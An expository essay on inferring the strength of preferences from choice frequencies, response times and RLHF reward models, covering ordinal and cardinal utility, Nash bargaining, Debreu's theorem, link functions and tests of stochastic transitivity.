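# Inferring the strength of preferences from choice probabilities, response times and learned reward models

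## What it takes to measure the strength of a preference

Preference strength, which economists also call intensity, is how much more a person wants one option than another. If two people both choose tea over coffee, one may barely care while the other can't stand coffee, and an observer can't tell them apart from one choice each. Researchers represent strength as the difference between two options' utilities, which are numbers that are higher the more a person prefers an option. Psychologists and economists have tried to estimate these differences from how consistently and how quickly people choose. AI developers now produce similar numbers in bulk by training neural networks on people's comparisons of chatbot answers. How good these numbers must be depends on their use, from a vote, which requires very little, to adding up the welfare of many people, which requires a great deal.

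### What single choices fix

If a person chooses once from every possible pair in a set of options, with no risk involved, and the choices are consistent, they reveal only the order of the options from worst to best. Hicks and Allen (1934) explained why in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value*. We could number five options, in ascending order of preference, as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5; as 1, 4, 9, 16, 25; or as 1, 2, 4, 5, 7. All three series predict the same choice from every pair, so more choices of this kind can't distinguish between them. But the steps between neighbouring numbers are equal in the first series, grow in the second, and alternate between small and large in the third.

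Economists call utility ordinal when its numbers only rank the options, so any change that preserves the order gives an equally valid set. With cardinal utility, differences are also comparable, and only the zero and the unit are a matter of convention, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. If *u* is a cardinal utility, the only equally valid alternatives are *au* + *b*, with *a* positive. The *b* cancels in every difference and the *a* in every ratio of differences, so "this change is worth twice as much to her as that one" stays true under every permitted set of numbers. Moscati (2013) dates the arrival of cardinal utility in economics to between 1909 and 1944, when economists were also turning to ordinal utility.

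A ranking does carry a little information about strength, as Baccelli (2023) points out in *Ordinal utility differences*. If a person ranks *a* above *b* above *c*, the gap from *a* to *c* must be at least as large as the gap from *a* to *b*, whatever numbers one uses, because the first gap contains the second. The ranking doesn't determine which gap is larger when the two lie end to end, or when they overlap and neither contains the other. Those tend to be the interesting cases. For example, two gaps lie end to end when we ask whether getting from bad to acceptable matters more to someone than getting from acceptable to good.

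### Four levels of information

The table sorts utility numbers by how much of their content is real information and how much is convention. It starts with a bare ranking, and each row adds information.

| What the numbers carry | What one may change without loss | A use that needs this much |
|---|---|---|
| The order of options | Anything that keeps each person's order | Majority voting |
| The order of utility differences | Anything that also keeps larger gaps larger | Finding which of two improvements one person wants more |
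| The ratio of differences within one person | Each person's zero and unit, separately | The Nash bargaining product |
| A unit shared between persons | Each person's zero, and one unit common to all | A sum of utilities |

Majority voting between two options uses only rankings. Rules that try to infer strength of preference from rankings can go wrong. The Borda count gives each option points according to its place on each voter's list, as if neighbouring places were equal distances apart. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, fifteen voters rank four options, and *z* beats *x* by 52 points to 51. One voter, who had ranked *x* immediately above *z*, then moves the other two options between them. She still prefers *x* to *z*, and the other voters' rankings are unchanged, but *x* now wins by 52 to 51. The result changes because the Borda count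 treats the number of options between *x* and *z* as a measure of how strongly she prefers *x*.

The order of differences shows which of two improvements a person wants more. If the set of options is rich enough, it also determines the ratios of the differences. Suppose the options vary continuously, like quantities of some good. One can find the halfway option, where the gap below equals the gap above, then halve each half, and continue until every option has a number. In *Determinateness of the Utility Function*, Basu (1982) proved that comparisons of differences yield cardinal utility when the utility function is continuous and the options form a connected space (roughly, one without breaks), but not in general. With only a few separate options, such as four job offers, the order of all the gaps can leave their ratios undetermined.

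The Nash bargaining product does need the ratios. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) considers two people who can both gain by cooperating but have to agree on how. It sets both people's utilities to zero at the disagreement point, which is the outcome if bargaining fails. It then requires the solution to meet a few conditions: no bargain should be chosen if another is better for both, a symmetrical situation should give equal gains, and removing options that were not chosen should not change the result. Nash derived from these conditions that the solution is the bargain with the largest product of the two gains. The choice of unit for each person's utility doesn't affect the solution, because doubling one person's numbers doubles every product.

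Nash derived his cardinal utilities from choices among lotteries. If a person prefers an even chance of *w* or *z* to an even chance of *y* or *x*, then the utility of *w* exceeds that of *x* by more than the utility of *y* exceeds that of *z*. Theorists dispute whether these differences measure strength of preference, because, as Baccelli and Mongin (2016) argue in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, the axioms behind them concern attitudes to risk, not how strongly anyone wants anything.

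Knowing only how people rank their options is not enough to apply the Nash product. Suppose Ana and Ben can agree on option *x*, which gives Ana a gain of 1 over the disagreement point and Ben a gain of 0.2, or on option *y*, which gives each of them 0.6. The products are 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 for *x* and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for *y*, so the rule picks *y*. Cubing Ana's numbers leaves her gain from *x* at 1 and disagreement at 0, but lowers her gain from *y* to 0.216. Her ranking doesn't change, and neither does any choice she would make between sure options. But the products are now 0.2 for *x* and about 0.13 for *y*, so the rule picks *x*. An observer who knows only Ana's ranking has no reason to prefer her original numbers to their cubes, and therefore no reason to choose one bargain over the other.

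The measurement need not be perfect, though. With Ben's numbers held fixed, *y* wins whenever Ana's gain from *y* is more than a third of her gain from *x*. It is therefore enough to know that getting from disagreement to *y* matters more to her than getting from *y* to *x*, since this puts her gain from *y* above half her gain from *x*. If Ben's gain from *x* rises to 0.4, Ana's threshold rises to two thirds, and knowing which difference is larger is no longer enough. Gains from *y* of 0.6 and 0.7 are both past halfway, but *x* wins at 0.6 and *y* wins at 0.7.

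Adding utilities requires still more, because Ana's unit and Ben's must be the same size. In the original example, both options have a total of 1.2. Doubling Ana's numbers, which only changes her unit, puts *x* ahead by 2.2 to 1.8. Doubling Ben's instead puts *y* ahead by 1.8 to 1.4. The Nash product picks *y* in all three cases. The choices each person makes alone can't establish a shared unit. Their zeros may differ, since adding a constant to all of Ana's numbers raises both totals equally.

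Without a shared unit, even good cardinal measurements of each person's preferences are of limited help in making collective decisions. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for turning people's rankings into a social ranking meets a short list of modest conditions, one of which rules out a dictator. Amartya Sen showed that the impossibility remains when cardinal utilities replace the rankings, as long as utilities can't be compared between people. Sen's result is the starting point of *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004). The Nash product avoids the impossibility by breaking one of Arrow's conditions, because its ranking of *x* and *y* depends on a third outcome, the disagreement point. It can therefore be used without a shared unit, but only where it is agreed what happens if the parties fail to reach a deal.

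### Do people have more than a ranking?

For much of the twentieth century, most economists would have been content to rank a person's preferences without measuring their strength. Vilfredo Pareto argued in his *Manual* of 1909 that demand theory, which explains what people buy at given prices, could do without measurable utility. Hicks and Allen worked out the details. They replaced marginal utility (the extra satisfaction from one more unit of a good) with the marginal rate of substitution (how much of one good would just make up for losing a unit of another). That rate depends only on which bundles of goods the person ranks as equal, and demand theory needs nothing more. From 1938 on, Paul Samuelson gave the programme its best-known form, in which choices reveal preferences. Utility differences seem unnecessary here, because the theory makes the same predictions without them and single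 choices among sure options don't reveal their size.

Baccelli and Mongin separate three claims in this doctrine, which they call ordinalism:

- Utility functions merely represent preferences.
- Preferences merely put options in order.
- Choices merely inform an observer about that order.

The claim that people have only a ranking of their options is about the people themselves, not just the evidence their choices provide. If it is true, their choices can reveal only a ranking. But choices could reveal only a ranking even if people wanted some things more strongly than others. Baccelli and Mongin find that Samuelson shifts from the view that utility is ordinal to the view that preference itself is ordinal, a step that needs its own argument.

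In 1934, Oskar Lange broke with the ordinalist view of preferences. Pareto had remarked that a consumer can tell whether a move from *x* to *w* satisfies him more than a move from *z* to *y*, but had set such comparisons aside as too imprecise for science. Lange took up the remark and argued that these comparisons would give a cardinal utility. His proof was faulty, but in 1936 the mathematician Franz Alt supplied a sound one from axioms for the relation "*w* is preferred to *x* by at least as much as *y* is to *z*". Allen had meanwhile replied to Lange that people do not express such comparisons in acts of choice, and that only introspection or asking people could support them. Lange and his followers more or less accepted this, so they kept the ordinalist view of choices even though they gave up the ordinalist view of preferences.

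Samuelson raised a different objection, to the requirement that differences add up if they are to behave like quantities. If *a* beats *b* by more than *c* beats *d*, and *b* beats *e* by more than *d* beats *f*, then *a* must beat *e* by more than *c* beats *f*. He called this restriction arbitrary and saw no reason in advance to expect people to obey it. Baccelli replies that the gaps a ranking alone can put in order do obey it. On his account, the step from ordinal to cardinal adds only completeness, which means that the gaps the ranking leaves undecided are compared too. This makes the condition less strange than Samuelson thought, though whether a given person's comparisons of those remaining gaps would add up is still an empirical question.

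The philosopher Patrick Suppes also rejected the ordinalist view of choices. In 1955, he and Muriel Winet described a housewife who owns a toaster and a waxer and may trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. Her choice is direct evidence of which of the two differences in preference is larger. One could also ask how much she would pay, or how long she would work, for each exchange, provided that she ranks amounts of money or work in the same way whichever appliance she holds. Baccelli and Mongin think the trading version succeeds because it involves real choices and its axioms are about differences in preference from the start. However, it was little used in experiments. Ten years later, Suppes and R. Duncan Luce wrote that they knew of no experiment that had tried to measure utility differences in this way.

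### Three kinds of evidence

Anyone who infers strength of preference from behaviour has to agree with Suppes that people have such strengths and that their behaviour can reveal them. But researchers mostly use evidence that is easier to collect than people's responses to offered trades.

Repeated choices are the oldest source of evidence about the strength of a preference. A person who takes tea nine times out of ten presumably prefers it by more than one who takes it six times out of ten, and the Bradley–Terry model uses a fixed formula to turn such frequencies into utility differences. Suppes accepted choice frequencies as evidence of strength, but Baccelli and Mongin disagree. They object that the axioms concern only frequencies, and that theorists devised the approach for people who either have no settled order of preference or make mistakes in acting on one. They think it would be odd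 to credit such people with an ordering of differences. The objection about the axioms seems right, and it means that the link from frequency to strength is an extra assumption about psychology. The other objection is weaker, because someone with settled preferences might make more mistakes when they only slightly prefer one option, and experiments can test whether this happens.

Response times are another source of evidence about the strength of a preference. The assumption is that people decide quickly when one option is far better and slowly when the two are close, so a slow choice suggests a small difference. Even a single choice then gives some information about strength as well as direction, if we know how fast that person usually decides.

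The newest measures of preference strength come from AI training. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) describes the procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see a prompt with two responses and mark the better one. Developers use these labels to train a reward model, a neural network that scores each response, so that preferred responses tend to score above rejected ones. The training target is the Bradley–Terry formula, with score differences in place of utility differences. The developers then train the language model to produce responses with a high average score over many prompts.

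The strength of a preference matters because a model is judged by its average over prompts. Suppose one version of a model corrects a dangerous error on a medical prompt, an improvement worth 100, while another version slightly improves the answers to two other prompts, worth 0.2 each. The second version is better on two of the three prompts but much worse on average. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only better-or-worse labels can pick the most preferred model in every case. They assume that all the labels express the developer's preferences, so the improvements can be added on a single scale. If the labels come from many people who want different things, the average must also combine different people's preferences, which requires a shared unit.

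Reward models also rarely have choice frequencies to learn from. Whitfill and Slocum note that preference datasets typically contain one comparison of any two responses, which cannot show how often people would choose each. The size of the gap between two scores therefore depends a good deal on the Bradley–Terry formula, which is best tested on data where people face the same choice many times.

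## From choice frequencies to utility differences

People often answer differently when they face the same choice again. In *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, Davidson and Marschak (1958) preferred to use the frequency of each answer as data, rather than dismiss reversals as errors or treat them as indifference. They suspected that treating reversals as indifference would make people indifferent to nearly everything. But one needs a model of why answers vary to say how much stronger a preference is at a choice rate of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent.

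### From Thurstone to the logit model

The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed such a model in 1927, for sensations rather than preferences. In the task, as Moscati describes it in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, a subject repeatedly compares two lights and says which is brighter. The answers fluctuate because of errors, distraction or changes in sensitivity, and Thurstone took the brighter light to be the one that the subject picks more than half the time.

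To get distances as well as an order, Thurstone assumed that each light produces an impression that varies around a fixed average, following a normal distribution. The difference between two impressions is then also normally distributed, around the difference between their averages. A person picks the brighter light almost every time when this average difference is large compared with the spread, and only slightly more than half the time when it is small. We can therefore calculate the average difference, in units of the spread, from how often the person picks the brighter light. Replacing lights with options and average impressions with utilities gives a random-utility model, in which a person picks the option whose utility plus random noise is highest at that moment.

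In 1952, the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simpler formula for paired comparisons. Each option *x* has a positive number *v*(*x*), and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is *v*(*x*) / [*v*(*x*) + *v*(*y*)]. Luce reached the same formula in 1959, for any number of options, by assuming that the odds between two options don't change when a third is added (independence from irrelevant alternatives). Odds multiply under this formula, so if someone chooses tea over coffee at odds of 3 to 1, and coffee over milk at 2 to 1, her odds of choosing tea over milk should be 6 to 1. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. If *u*(*x*) is the natural logarithm of *v*(*x*), then *u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*) is the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing *x* over *y* (the log-odds).

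Economists know the formula best from the logit model that Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s, which connects it to noise like Thurstone's. The model assumes that the noise on each option is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which the probability of a draw below *z* is exp(−e^(−*z*)). The person chooses *x* whenever the noise on *y* is smaller than *d* plus the noise on *x*, where *d* = *u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*).

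1. Hold the noise on *x* fixed at some value *n*, and write *s* for e^(−*n*). The probability that the noise on *y* falls below *n* + *d* is exp(−*s*·e^(−*d*)).
2. Over many trials, *s* varies with density e^(−*s*) on the positive numbers.
3. The overall probability of choosing *x* is the average of step 1 over all values of *s*. This is the integral of exp(−*s*(1 + e^(−*d*))) from zero to infinity, which equals 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)).

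This is the logistic curve, and it is the Bradley–Terry formula with *v* = e^*u*. A utility difference of 1 gives a choice rate of 73 per cent, and a difference of 2 gives 88 per cent. The difference is the natural logarithm of the odds, so odds of 73 to 27, or about 2.7, give a difference of about 1, and odds of 88 to 12, or about 7.3, give a difference of about 2. If a person chooses tea over coffee 73 per cent of the time, and coffee over milk 73 per cent of the time, the model therefore predicts that she chooses tea over milk 88 per cent of the time.

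These utility differences are measured relative to the size of the noise. If the noise on every option doubled, a utility difference would have to be twice as large to produce the same 73 per cent. Researchers often fit McFadden's model to a whole population, such as commuters choosing between car and bus, and then the noise includes differences in taste between people. If 73 per cent of the commuters drive, each one may still have a firm preference and always choose the same option.

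### Debreu's theorem

The logistic curve is a strong assumption. Gerard Debreu's 1958 paper *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* showed that one can derive utility differences from choice rates without assuming any particular curve. Let *P*(*a*, *b*) be the probability that a person picks *a* when she must choose between *a* and *b*. Debreu looked for a utility function *u* such that *u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*) ≥ *u*(*c*) − *u*(*d*) exactly when *P*(*a*, *b*) ≥ *P*(*c*, *d*).

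In the form that Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, gives the theorem, such utilities exist if the choice rates meet two conditions:

- **Quadruple condition:** *P*(*a*, *b*) ≥ *P*(*c*, *d*) if and only if *P*(*a*, *c*) ≥ *P*(*b*, *d*).
- **Solvability:** if *P*(*a*, *b*) ≥ *π* ≥ *P*(*a*, *c*), for any *π* strictly between 0 and 1, then there is an option *e* for which *P*(*a*, *e*) = *π*.

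The quadruple condition must hold if utility differences determine the rates, because *u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*) ≥ *u*(*c*) − *u*(*d*) can be rearranged as *u*(*a*) − *u*(*c*) ≥ *u*(*b*) − *u*(*d*). For example, if tea beats coffee more often than juice beats milk, tea must beat juice more often than coffee beats milk. Ryan constructs a case where the condition fails, in which the choice rate rises with the utility difference up to 75 per cent and then stays there. If two options are good, one slightly better than the other, and a third is far worse, the best beats the second-best more than half the time, but both beat the worst exactly 75 per cent of the time. No utilities can reproduce this pattern in Debreu's sense.

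Solvability requires that if two choice rates occur against *a*, every rate between them also occurs against *a*. This is plausible when the options are sums of money but impossible when they are four job offers. Dana Scott showed in 1964 that the quadruple condition is not sufficient without some such requirement on the set of options. But solvability is stricter than necessary. Ryan describes someone who picks the better option at least 75 per cent of the time, however slight its advantage. Rates between 50 and 75 per cent never occur, so solvability fails, but utility differences still order all the rates correctly.

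Under Debreu's conditions, the utilities are unique up to the choice of zero and unit, as Davidson and Marschak note, because the halving procedure used for direct comparisons of differences also works here. An option *c* lies midway between *a* and *b* if *a* beats *c* exactly as often as *c* beats *b*, and repeated halving assigns a utility to every option. One can then plot choice rates against utility differences to find the curve that connects them, which Bradley, Terry and McFadden had to assume.

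This uniqueness holds only if one represents the rates by differences. Baccelli and Mongin call such a utility relatively cardinal. Suppose three options have utilities 0, 1 and 2. Exponentiating them gives Luce's *v* numbers, 1, 2.7 and 7.4. The utilities are equally spaced, and neighbouring *v* numbers have equal ratios. Both scales predict the same choice rates, the utilities through their differences and the *v* numbers through their ratios. Luce's numbers form a ratio scale, meaning one can multiply them all by the same positive number but cannot add a constant.

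The choice between the two scales can change the outcome of a bargain. In the example of Ana and Ben, the Nash product is larger for *y* than for *x* if Ana's gain from *y* is more than a third of her gain from *x*. Suppose she chooses *y* over the disagreement outcome 73 per cent of the time, and *x* over *y* 73 per cent of the time. On the difference scale, her gain from *y* is half her gain from *x*, so *y* has the larger product. On Luce's scale, her gains are 1.7 from *y* and 6.4 from *x*, a ratio of 27 per cent, so *x* has the larger product. Baccelli and Mongin think a utility function can represent preference differences despite relative cardinality, and that seems right for the claim that Ana's two preferences are equally strong. But the Nash product multiplies gains, and Ana's choice rates give no reason to prefer one scale for computing them. Nash had a reason to use his scale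 because he derived utilities from choices among lotteries.

### What depends on the link function

Few data sets are rich enough for Debreu's method. Suppose there are only three options, and a person chooses *a* over *c* most often, *a* over *b* less often, and *b* over *c* least often, though still more than half the time. If we set the utility of *c* at 0 and that of *a* at 1, the order of these rates implies only that the utility of *b* is between 0 and one half.

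To get a single value, researchers assume a link function, which turns a utility difference into a choice probability. They call the model Fechnerian if the same function holds for all pairs, so that the choice probability depends only on the utility difference. McFadden's noise leads to the logistic link and Thurstone's to the normal link. The table compares these with a linear link, under which equal increases in the utility difference raise the choice rate by the same amount until it reaches 100 per cent. Each entry is the implied utility difference divided by the difference that the same link assigns to a rate of 73 per cent.

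| Choice rate | Logistic link | Normal link | Linear link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 88% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 95% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 5.0 | 2.2 |

All three links give the same ranking of utility differences by size. They give different ratios between those differences, and the discrepancy grows as choices become more consistent. When one option is chosen 99 per cent of the time, the logistic link gives a difference about a fifth larger than the normal link does, and more than twice as large as the linear link does.

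Data can rule out some links. If tea beats coffee and coffee beats milk 73 per cent of the time each, then tea should beat milk 88 per cent of the time under the logistic link, 89 per cent under the normal link and 96 per cent under the linear link. A few hundred repetitions would be enough to reject either the linear link or the other two, but distinguishing 88 from 89 per cent would require several thousand answers to the same question from a person whose tastes never changed. Researchers therefore tend to choose between the logistic and the normal link for convenience. The choice makes little difference at moderate rates, but it may determine whether one preference is estimated to be four times as strong as another.

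Even Debreu's approach fails when a person chooses one option exactly 100 per cent of the time. Davidson and Marschak point out that a person always takes six cents over five, and also always takes thousands of dollars over nothing. If equal choice rates meant equal differences in utility, the extra cent would be worth as much to her as the thousands of dollars. They quote an old rule from psychophysics (the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli) that differences noticed equally often are equal, unless people always or never notice them. They thought the theory needed the same exception, but did not work out how to change the axioms to allow for it.

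### When the form of the noise is unknown

A link function is an assumption about noise, and without one we can't tell from choice rates even which option has the higher utility. Suppose a person's momentary utility for *x* exceeds that for *y* by 1 in 60 per cent of trials and falls short by 2 in the other 40 per cent. She chooses *x* more often, but the mean difference is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so *x* has the lower mean utility. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) gives the general result, which it describes as well known among specialists but rarely stated. If the noise may have any shape, any choice rates fit both a random-utility model in which *x* has the higher mean utility and one in which *y* does.

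Lopsided noise can arise naturally. In an example from the same paper, a person chooses between 1 unit of money for sure and a one-in-twenty chance of 20. Her utility for an amount *m* is *m*^*α*, and her attitude to risk *α* varies uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4 from one occasion to the next. She takes the gamble when *α* is above 1, which happens 40 per cent of the time. The gamble's expected utility is at most 0.83 below that of the sure amount, but it can be as much as 2.31 above. On average it is about 0.05 higher, although she usually turns the gamble down.

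The average utility may not reflect her true preference in this case. One could instead find, for each value of *α*, the sure amount she would consider exactly as good as the gamble. These amounts average about 0.88, which is less than 1, so by this measure she prefers the sure option. Still, the example shows that an option can be chosen more often and have a lower mean utility. It also shows that when tastes fluctuate, the mean depends on the scale on which one averages.

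Stronger assumptions about noise let one infer more. If the noise is symmetric around its mean, the option that a person chooses more than half the time has the higher mean utility. If the noise also has the same distribution for every pair, a higher choice rate means a larger difference in mean utility. Inferring the ratios of these differences requires either a specific link function or a set of options as rich as Debreu's. These assumptions are all hard to check because nobody observes momentary utilities. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues propose using response times to avoid some of them.

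The assumption about noise has changed conclusions in practice. In 2000, Buschena and Zilberman compared rival theories with expected utility theory, in which people value a gamble by the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report that the data favoured the rival theories when the analysis assumed that noise was equally large in all choices. When the analysis of the same data allowed the size of the noise to vary between choices, no rival improved on expected utility. Since the theories assign different utilities to the same gambles, the assumption about noise also affected the estimated strengths of preference.

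Ryan recounts that Schmidt and Neugebauer studied the same issue in 2007 by having 24 people make the same 28 choices between gambles on three consecutive days. Most of the answers that violated expected utility came from people who had also changed their answers to the questions involved. This fits the view that many apparent violations are noise, although Ryan also cites experiments that point the other way.

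### Do choice frequencies measure strength?

Baccelli and Mongin object that the axioms concern only choice frequencies. Their objection would apply even to a person whose choice rates met all of Debreu's conditions. Her utility differences would summarise how often she chooses each option, and interpreting them as strength of preference would require a separate argument.

Suppes and Luce moved easily between the two ideas. In *Behavioristic Foundations of Utility*, Suppes even tried to use a theory of learning to derive a utility function for people whose choices vary. In that theory, choice probabilities settle as rewards reinforce some responses over others. This would explain where the frequencies come from, but a history of rewards isn't obviously the same as strength of preference, so it doesn't answer Baccelli and Mongin.

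Psychophysics offers a better answer. When people judge which of two lights is brighter or which of two sounds is louder, they make fewer mistakes the further apart the stimuli are. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call this perhaps one of the most robust facts in psychology. An experimenter can measure brightness with an instrument, so it isn't circular to say that errors depend on the size of the difference. No such instrument exists for preferences, but people can rate options separately from choosing between them. In 1937, John Dashiell used ratings to establish which colours people liked more, and found that their choices were more consistent between colours whose ratings were further apart. This is the kind of separate argument that Baccelli and Mongin's objection requires, provided one accepts that ratings are evidence of strength.

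Mosteller and Nogee ran an early test with real stakes, reported in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (1951) and described by Moscati. Ten Harvard students and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard repeatedly accepted or refused small gambles. They saw a hand of poker dice and knew the odds of beating it by rolling five dice. Those who played received between 2.5 cents and $5.07 if they won and paid 5 cents if they lost. Mosteller and Nogee looked for combinations of prize and odds at which a subject was indifferent, which they took to mean that he played about half the time.

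Mosteller and Nogee set the utility of refusing at 0 and that of losing 5 cents at −1, and assumed expected utility. If the chance of winning is *p*, indifference means that *p* times the utility of the prize equals 1 − *p*, so the prize has a utility of (1 − *p*)/*p*. For example, if someone is indifferent between refusing and a one-in-three chance of winning, the prize has a utility of 2. They estimated these utilities only from gambles that subjects accepted about half the time, so the remaining choices could serve as a test. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, subjects chose the option with the higher estimated utility more often when the utility difference was larger, though they did not always choose it.

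Part of this result is unsurprising, since anyone who likes money will play more often when the prize for beating the same hand goes up. The more informative finding is that utilities estimated from choices with frequencies near 50 per cent also helped to predict the other choices. Baccelli and Mongin could still reply that these utilities came from gambles and so reflect attitudes to risk. Dashiell's colour choices avoid this problem because they involved no risk.

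Choice frequency also doesn't always seem to reflect strength of preference. Baccelli and Mongin retell an example that the statistician Leonard Savage described in a letter to Luce. A boy can't decide between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, though he leans slightly towards the pony. He also can't decide between the pony and a better bicycle, though he leans slightly towards the bicycle. But when he has to choose between the two bicycles, he takes the better one without hesitation. Suppose that in each of the difficult choices he picks the option he leans towards 55 per cent of the time. Each choice then has log-odds of 0.2. Since differences must add up, he should choose the better bicycle over the ordinary one with log-odds of 0.4, or 60 per cent of the time, but he takes it nearly every time.

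Some other link function could fit these three rates, but it would have to give 55 per cent for one step and nearly 100 per cent for two. A more natural explanation is that the bicycles are easy to compare. The better one has everything the other has and more, so the boy chooses it consistently even if he doesn't care much about the extras. Luce and Suppes admitted that they could not fully answer the objection. Ryan mentions that Fechnerian models in general have a similar weakness, since people hardly ever choose an option that is plainly worse in every respect, however small the loss.

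## Testing the model with stochastic transitivity

Savage's example of the pony and the two bicycles suggests that choice rates depend on more than utility differences. Researchers can test this with just three options and the choice rates for each pair. If utility differences alone determine the rates, any two rates constrain the third. Psychologists call such constraints stochastic transitivity.

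### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

Suppose a person picks *a* over *b* more than half the time, and *b* over *c* more than half the time. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) compares three conditions on how often the person must then pick *a* over *c*, and matches each condition with the model that allows exactly the choice rates that satisfy it. The table adds the Bradley–Terry model for comparison.

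| Condition | *a* over *c* must be | If the other rates are 70% and 80% | What the choice rate depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Above half | Above 50% | The utility difference divided by any difficulty specific to the pair |
| Moderate | Above the lower of the two rates, or all three equal | Above 70% | The utility difference divided by a distance between the options |
| Strong | Above the higher of the two rates | Above 80% | The two utilities, through one function for all pairs |
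| Bradley–Terry | Fixed by multiplying the odds | 90% | The utility difference, through the logistic link |

Each condition implies the ones above it. Suppose a person picks *a* over *b* 70 per cent of the time, *b* over *c* 80 per cent and *a* over *c* 75 per cent. Her choices pass the moderate test but fail the strong one. Under Bradley–Terry, she should pick *a* over *c* about 90 per cent of the time, because the odds of 7 to 3 and 4 to 1 multiply to about 9.3 to 1. Her log-odds are 0.85 for *a* over *b*, 1.39 for *b* over *c* and 1.10 for *a* over *c*. If these were utility differences, the gap from *a* to *c* would be smaller than the gap from *b* to *c*, which is impossible if *a* ranks above *b* and *b* above *c*.

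A Fechnerian model always passes the strong test. The difference between *a* and *c* is the sum of two positive differences, so it is larger than either, and the link function turns a larger difference into a higher rate. This is true of every link function, so a single clear failure rules out all of them, including the logistic and normal curves.

Strong transitivity guarantees only an ordinal utility. Amos Tversky and Edward Russo proved in 1969 that it is equivalent to a looser model called simple scalability. In this model, the rate of choosing an option rises with its utility and falls with the utility of the other option, but it need not depend on the difference between them. The utilities can therefore be changed in any way that keeps their order, as long as the function that turns them into choice rates is adjusted to match.

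Telling the two models apart requires at least four options. Suppose *a* beats *b* 70 per cent of the time, *b* beats *c* 60 per cent, *c* beats *d* 60 per cent, *a* beats *c* 75 per cent, *b* beats *d* 80 per cent and *a* beats *d* 90 per cent. Every triple satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. But every Fechnerian model also meets Debreu's quadruple condition, which implies that *a* should beat *c* at least as often as *b* beats *d*, because *a* beats *b* more often than *c* beats *d*. The actual rates are 75 and 80 per cent, so no Fechnerian model fits them.

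Luce discovered a stricter test that is specific to Bradley–Terry. If we observe one choice from each pair, the cycle "*a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, *c* over *a*" must be exactly as likely as the reverse cycle. If people choose *a* over *b* 70 per cent of the time, *b* over *c* 80 per cent and *a* over *c* 75 per cent, the first cycle has a probability of 14 per cent and the reverse cycle 4.5 per cent, so Bradley–Terry doesn't fit these rates.

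### Easy and difficult comparisons

Savage's example doesn't fit the Bradley–Terry model, but it happens to pass the strong test, since the boy chooses between the two bicycles more consistently than he makes either of the difficult choices. It would fail if he liked the pony slightly more than both bicycles. If he picked the pony over the better bicycle 51 per cent of the time, strong transitivity would require him always to pick the pony over the ordinary bicycle, because he always picks the better bicycle over the ordinary one. Removing the bell from the better bicycle would then have to turn a nearly even choice into a certain one.

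The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen made the same point about bundles of goods in 1958, and Tversky later made it about holidays. Someone who can't decide between Paris and Rome will probably still hesitate if the trip to Paris comes with a small cash bonus, though she would never turn down the bonus if both trips were to Paris. In both cases, the two nearly identical options are easy to compare, but comparing either with the third means weighing many unlike things against each other. Choice rates seem to depend on how easily people can compare two options as well as on how much better one is.

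In an experiment that He and Natenzon describe, Tversky and Russo tested this by showing prison inmates in Michigan pairs of rectangles and asking them to pick the one with the larger area. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which were equal in area but differed in shape. The inmates picked the larger rectangle 85 per cent of the time against the one with a similar shape, and 67 per cent against the one with a different shape. The difference in area was the same in both cases, but the log-odds are 1.73 and 0.71, so someone inferring the areas with Bradley–Terry would conclude that one difference was more than twice the other.

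He and Natenzon give two further examples. Soltani, De Martino and Camerer (2012) studied choices between lotteries by 21 students at Caltech, and adjusted a high-risk and a low-risk lottery until each student picked them about equally often. A third lottery was better than the low-risk one in every respect. Students picked it over the low-risk lottery 95 per cent of the time, but over the high-risk one 78 per cent of the time. Lea and Ryan (2015) studied how female túngara frogs chose between three recorded male calls that differed in speed and attractiveness.

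| Options *a*, *b*, *c* | *a* over *b* | *b* over *c* | *a* over *c* | Bradley–Terry prediction for *a* over *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger rectangle, similar shape, different shape | 85% | 50% | 67% | 85% |
| Dominating, low-risk, high-risk lottery | 95% | 50% | 78% | 95% |
| Three frog calls | 63% | 84% | 69% | 90% |

All of these triples fail the strong test and pass the moderate one, but He and Natenzon chose them as illustrations, so they don't show how common the pattern is. He and Natenzon quote a 1992 review in which Barbara Mellers and colleagues report that strong transitivity frequently fails, while weak and moderate transitivity often hold, with a few exceptions.

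### How much data a test needs

Failures of weak transitivity would be more serious, because then no ranking would fit the majority choices. Tversky reported such patterns in human choices in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), and later researchers looked for them in honey bees and grey jays. Most of these tests assume that transitivity holds and check whether the data contradict it. Toyoda points out in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) that a small experiment may find no contradiction only because it has too little data.

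Toyoda reverses the test by assuming that weak transitivity fails and asking whether the data rule this out. For three options, the test measures how far the observed rates are from the nearest set of rates that forms a cycle. If a person answers each pair 20 times and picks *a* over *b* 14 times, *b* over *c* 16 times and *a* over *c* 15 times, the result is significant at the 5 per cent level. If all three observed rates are 55 per cent, reaching significance takes more than 420 answers per pair.

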